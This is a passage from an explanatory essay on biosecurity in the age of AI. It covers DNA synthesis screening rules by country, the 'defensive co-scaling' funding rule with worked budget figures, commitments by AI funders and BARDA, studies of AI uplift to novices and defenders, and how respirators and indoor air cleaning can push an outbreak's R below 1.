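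A company that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner. A voluntary system therefore puts careful companies at a disadvantage, which is why some of them want a law. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

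*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the rules in several countries. The table combines its account with the American policy of November 2026.

| Place | Legal position | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and their suppliers |
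| California | State law in force | Covers public universities only |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; later, every company selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Guidance issued in October 2024 | Nobody; screening is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled in a dispute over genetic modification | Nobody yet |
| China and India | No national policy | Nobody, though China's largest providers say they screen |

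The American policy is the strictest adopted so far. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers and use software that NIST has tested. The software will report flagged orders directly to the authorities. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job the software has not authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

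The policy still does not cover private buyers, and an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. They would also require foreign suppliers to screen orders if they want to sell to Americans, who buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

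A lack of funding could weaken even the present policy, because NIST is required to write standards and test suppliers only as far as its funding allows. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). About 10 per cent visibly screen now, so that target looks out of reach without laws in more countries.

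IFP, an American think tank, treats screening as a way to buy time while others build defences. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports a similar view from Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University. She calls screening necessary but only one of many measures, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help against natural pandemics.

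### Defensive co-scaling

How much more money depends on how fast the danger grows. Red Queen Bio, a company founded in 2025 by Nikolai Eroshenko and Hannu Rajaniemi, starts from the premise that biological risk grows exponentially with AI ability, while governments have kept biodefence budgets roughly flat. Its answer is "defensive co-scaling", which means making biological defence grow at the same rate as AI. As a rule for spending, this is

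B(t) / B(0) = A(t) / A(0),

where A(t) is the biological ability of AI in year t and B(t) is spending on defence that year.

Suppose ability doubles every year and spending starts at $100 million. The rule requires $200 million after one year and $3.2 billion after five. A budget that grew by 3 per cent a year would reach only $116 million after five years.

The rule may require more spending than necessary, because AI also makes defenders more productive. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much protection as it did the year before, spending has to grow by a factor of only 2/1.5, or about 1.33, a year. It then reaches about $420 million after five years.

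But it can also lead to too little funding, because biological defences take time to build. If a countermeasure takes three years from funding to delivery, this year's budget has to match the threat three years from now. If the threat doubles every year, it will be eight times as large by then, so the starting budget should be $800 million instead of $100 million. Software defenders face the same problem, but their delays last weeks or months.

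There is no agreed measure of A either. Compute is easy to count, but if ability grows only with the logarithm of compute, as Barak has argued, a budget tied to compute would grow much faster than the danger. Tying the budget to the AI industry's income would be simpler and would provide a source of money. But if the AI boom ended and that income fell, defence budgets would shrink too, while open-weight models already downloaded would remain just as dangerous. A sensible rule would let spending rise with AI but never fall automatically.

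Red Queen Bio is tiny by these standards. It raised $15 million in November 2025, in a round led by OpenAI, to map the threats AI makes possible and develop medical countermeasures in advance (TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity*). To double every year, its funding would have to reach $480 million by late 2030. Private investors may hesitate to provide that much, since a treatment for an attack that never happens has few buyers apart from governments.

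In December 2025 the company and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had devised changes that made a routine method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient. This is good evidence that AI can improve laboratory work, but the method is useful to anyone with a laboratory and is not itself a countermeasure.

OpenAI has since concentrated on giving defenders access to its models. It introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026 and published a plan for biological defence, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), in June. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to help vetted developers build defensive tools and extends access to the model to selected agencies of the US government and its allies. Access can grow as fast as the models improve, but the harder half of co-scaling is paying for factories, clinical trials and stockpiles.

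### What funders have committed

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest new funding promise. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its work on "AI resilience", which covers biology, computer security, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. According to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this work in 2026. An equal split among the four areas would give biology about $33 million.

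The foundation's larger figures cover more than AI resilience. It expects to invest over $1 billion within a year across several programmes, and $25 billion in later years in resilience and curing diseases combined. These are planned amounts, and Zaremba gives no separate figure for biological defence.

Public budgets are larger, but they have not followed the co-scaling rule. BARDA, the American agency that pays for the development of vaccines and treatments against pandemics and biological attacks, received about $1 billion from Congress for 2024. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 of BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, almost four times the foundation's first round of resilience grants. mRNA, the technology used in the Moderna vaccine, suits unexpected pathogens because manufacturers can change the target without redesigning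 the whole production process. A government that doubts the technology could move the money to other vaccines, but ending the projects loses time even if the total budget stays the same.

### Uplift to novices

How urgent these measures are depends partly on whether AI helps unskilled people make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices. This does not show that the models provide such help, and controlled studies have had mixed results.

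In 2025 Anthropic asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. But writing a plan is different from carrying it out. That summer, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks over several weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

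The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Active Site estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a moderate reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The two studies suggest that in 2025 AI helped novices much more with planning than with laboratory work. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about what a novice could do in December 2026. They also provide little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from a good plan.

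### Uplift to defenders

AI has helped defenders mainly with the early stages of their work. Researchers have used protein design to make molecules that attach to influenza viruses and to the virus that causes COVID-19, which could lead to treatments. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* adds that similar molecules can capture a pathogen from a sample, making it easier to detect. These molecules must still go through trials before they can protect anyone. Attackers skip that stage, so the same help with design completes a larger share of their work than of a defender's.

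AI can also search news and health reports for signs of an outbreak. The Canadian company BlueDot used such a system to flag the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, a day after human editors at ProMED, a disease-reporting service, had circulated a warning. Most governments outside Asia waited until March to impose strict measures. An alarm a week earlier would have helped only if someone had been ready to act on it.

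### Clean air and respirators

Slow vaccine development is only one reason to think biology favours attack. A contagious pathogen released in one place spreads without further effort from the attacker, while the defender has to protect whole populations and may not know what the pathogen is until many people are ill. If AI lets attackers design new pathogens quickly, a defence that needs a separate vaccine for each one will always be behind.

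Physical protection avoids this problem, because a filter catches airborne particles whatever pathogen they carry. Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation will prioritise defences that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. An attacker with a much better AI model gains little against a respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters air.

Such measures do not have to be perfect. Let R be the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. If clean air prevents a share x of infections and respirators prevent a share y of those that remain, the outbreak shrinks when

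R × (1 − x) × (1 − y) < 1.

Suppose R is 3, clean air prevents 40 per cent of infections and respirators prevent half of the rest. Then R falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the outbreak dies out before anyone has a vaccine. Neither measure would be enough alone. But against a pathogen with an R of 6, the same two measures leave R at 1.8. They would slow the outbreak and give vaccine makers more time, but not stop it.

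The reply is strong for airborne diseases, which are also the hardest to avoid. It does not cover diseases that spread through food, water or insects, or attacks on crops. It also does not fully answer Greenblatt's worry about mirror bacteria, because respirators cannot protect forests and farmland. Even against airborne diseases, people have to wear the equipment properly, and they will take it off at home, where many infections happen.

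The equipment also has to exist before an attack. In March 2020 the US health department said the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the masks the country would need in a full pandemic. Factories took months to catch up, and fitting better filters in every school and hospital would take years.

Stockpiles are affordable. At $30 each, reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers, the people who keep food, power and hospitals running, would cost a country $1.5 billion. That is more than eleven times the OpenAI Foundation's first round of resilience grants, but a small sum for a large government. The country would need to replace worn-out respirators and filters, but it would not have to double its spending each time AI models became twice as good at biology.

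This is the best answer to the claim that biology favours attack. Defensive co-scaling makes most sense for vaccines, treatments and screening software, which have to keep up with what attackers can design. Respirators and air filters need a large upfront payment, and the main obstacle is persuading a government to pay before an outbreak.
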